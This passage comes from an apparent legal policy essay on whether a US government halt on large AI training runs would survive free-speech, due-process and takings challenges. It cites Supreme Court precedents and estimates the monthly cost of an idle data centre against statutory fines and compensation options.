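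A halt based on a compute threshold restricts the use of machines regardless of what the model will output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the law was not aimed at books. An AI company could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983) in response, which struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. The company would argue that chips are to AI what paper and ink are to newspapers, and that a halt also falls on a few large companies. I think the government has the better argument, provided the order covers only large computations and the record shows a real danger.

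A ban on publishing AI research would be far riskier. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is hard to do for a paper about training methods.

### What hearing the government must give

The Constitution also requires due process before the government deprives a company of property, but a company cannot demand its own hearing on every general rule. *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) arose after Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. The Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings on a measure that affected everyone. A halt on all training above a threshold is similar, although it would affect far fewer companies.

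The company should still get a chance to show that its run is below the threshold, though in urgent cases this hearing can come after the halt. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine at once, partly because the owner could quickly ask for relief. A halt statute could copy that law's five-day deadline for answering such requests.

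Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A company halfway through a licensed training run has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only ordered chips.

### Whether a halt is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". If the government seized the chips and used them, it would have to pay the owners. If it only banned one use of the chips, the case law would mostly favour the government.

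In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), gold mine owners sought compensation because the government had closed their mines in 1942 for nearly three years. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and because wartime often requires such restrictions. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the government had in effect temporarily taken the right to mine gold. The precedent fits an AI halt well, except that the Court relied partly on the needs of wartime.

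In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sought compensation after a planning agency stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. They argued that losing all use of their land, even temporarily, automatically entitled them to payment. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that judges must weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The majority added that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

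A five-year halt would invite that scepticism. The land at Lake Tahoe was still there after 32 months, and the gold was still in the ground, but AI chips lose most of their value in five years, so a temporary ban could cause a permanent loss. The government would reply that the company can still use the chips to run existing models for customers, unless the halt also covered running models.

A dormant statute would help the government defend against compensation claims, because a company that buys chips after Congress passes the law knows the risk. The Supreme Court has held that such notice does not defeat a claim by itself, but it does affect what an owner could reasonably expect.

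### What an idle data centre costs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. For a hypothetical $55 billion site, we can make the rough assumptions that the chips last five years, everything else lasts twenty, and the company pays 8 percent a year for its capital.

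| Cost | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment | $35 billion over 60 months | $583 million |
| Building and other equipment | $20 billion over 240 months | $83 million |
| Capital | 8 percent a year on $55 billion | $367 million |
| Total | | About $1 billion |

The table leaves out electricity because an idle site uses much less of it. Renting half a million chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.1 billion a month, so the estimate is at least plausible.

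The maximum fine in the AI Kill Switch Act is $20 million a day, or about $600 million a month. If that were the only penalty, a company losing $1 billion a month on an idle site would lose less by disobeying, and it would have a new model at the end. Prison terms and contempt fines would make disobeying less attractive, but the company would still have good reason to sue, lobby and look for loopholes.

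Full compensation for ten such sites at the same rate would cost the government more than $120 billion a year. Companies might also build more data centres if they expected the government to pay for idle ones. Governments may still agree to pay, as Germany did in 2021, when it agreed to give four power companies about €2.4 billion over its decision to phase out nuclear energy.

The cheapest way to help the company is to let it use the chips for other work. If it could run existing models on three quarters of them at the same profit, its loss would fall to about $260 million a month, well below the fine. Congress could then pay only companies that had obeyed the order and still could not use their chips. Section 706 of the Communications Act contains a possible procedure, although it covers payment for government use of a facility, not for closing one. The president sets an amount, and an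 owner who rejects it gets 75 percent at once and can sue for the rest.

A promise of payment would also help keep the halt in force during a lawsuit. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges generally have no reason to block a taking when the owner can get compensation afterwards. The promise would therefore weaken the company's argument that it needed to resume training before the case ended, though a court could still block an order that the statute did not authorise.
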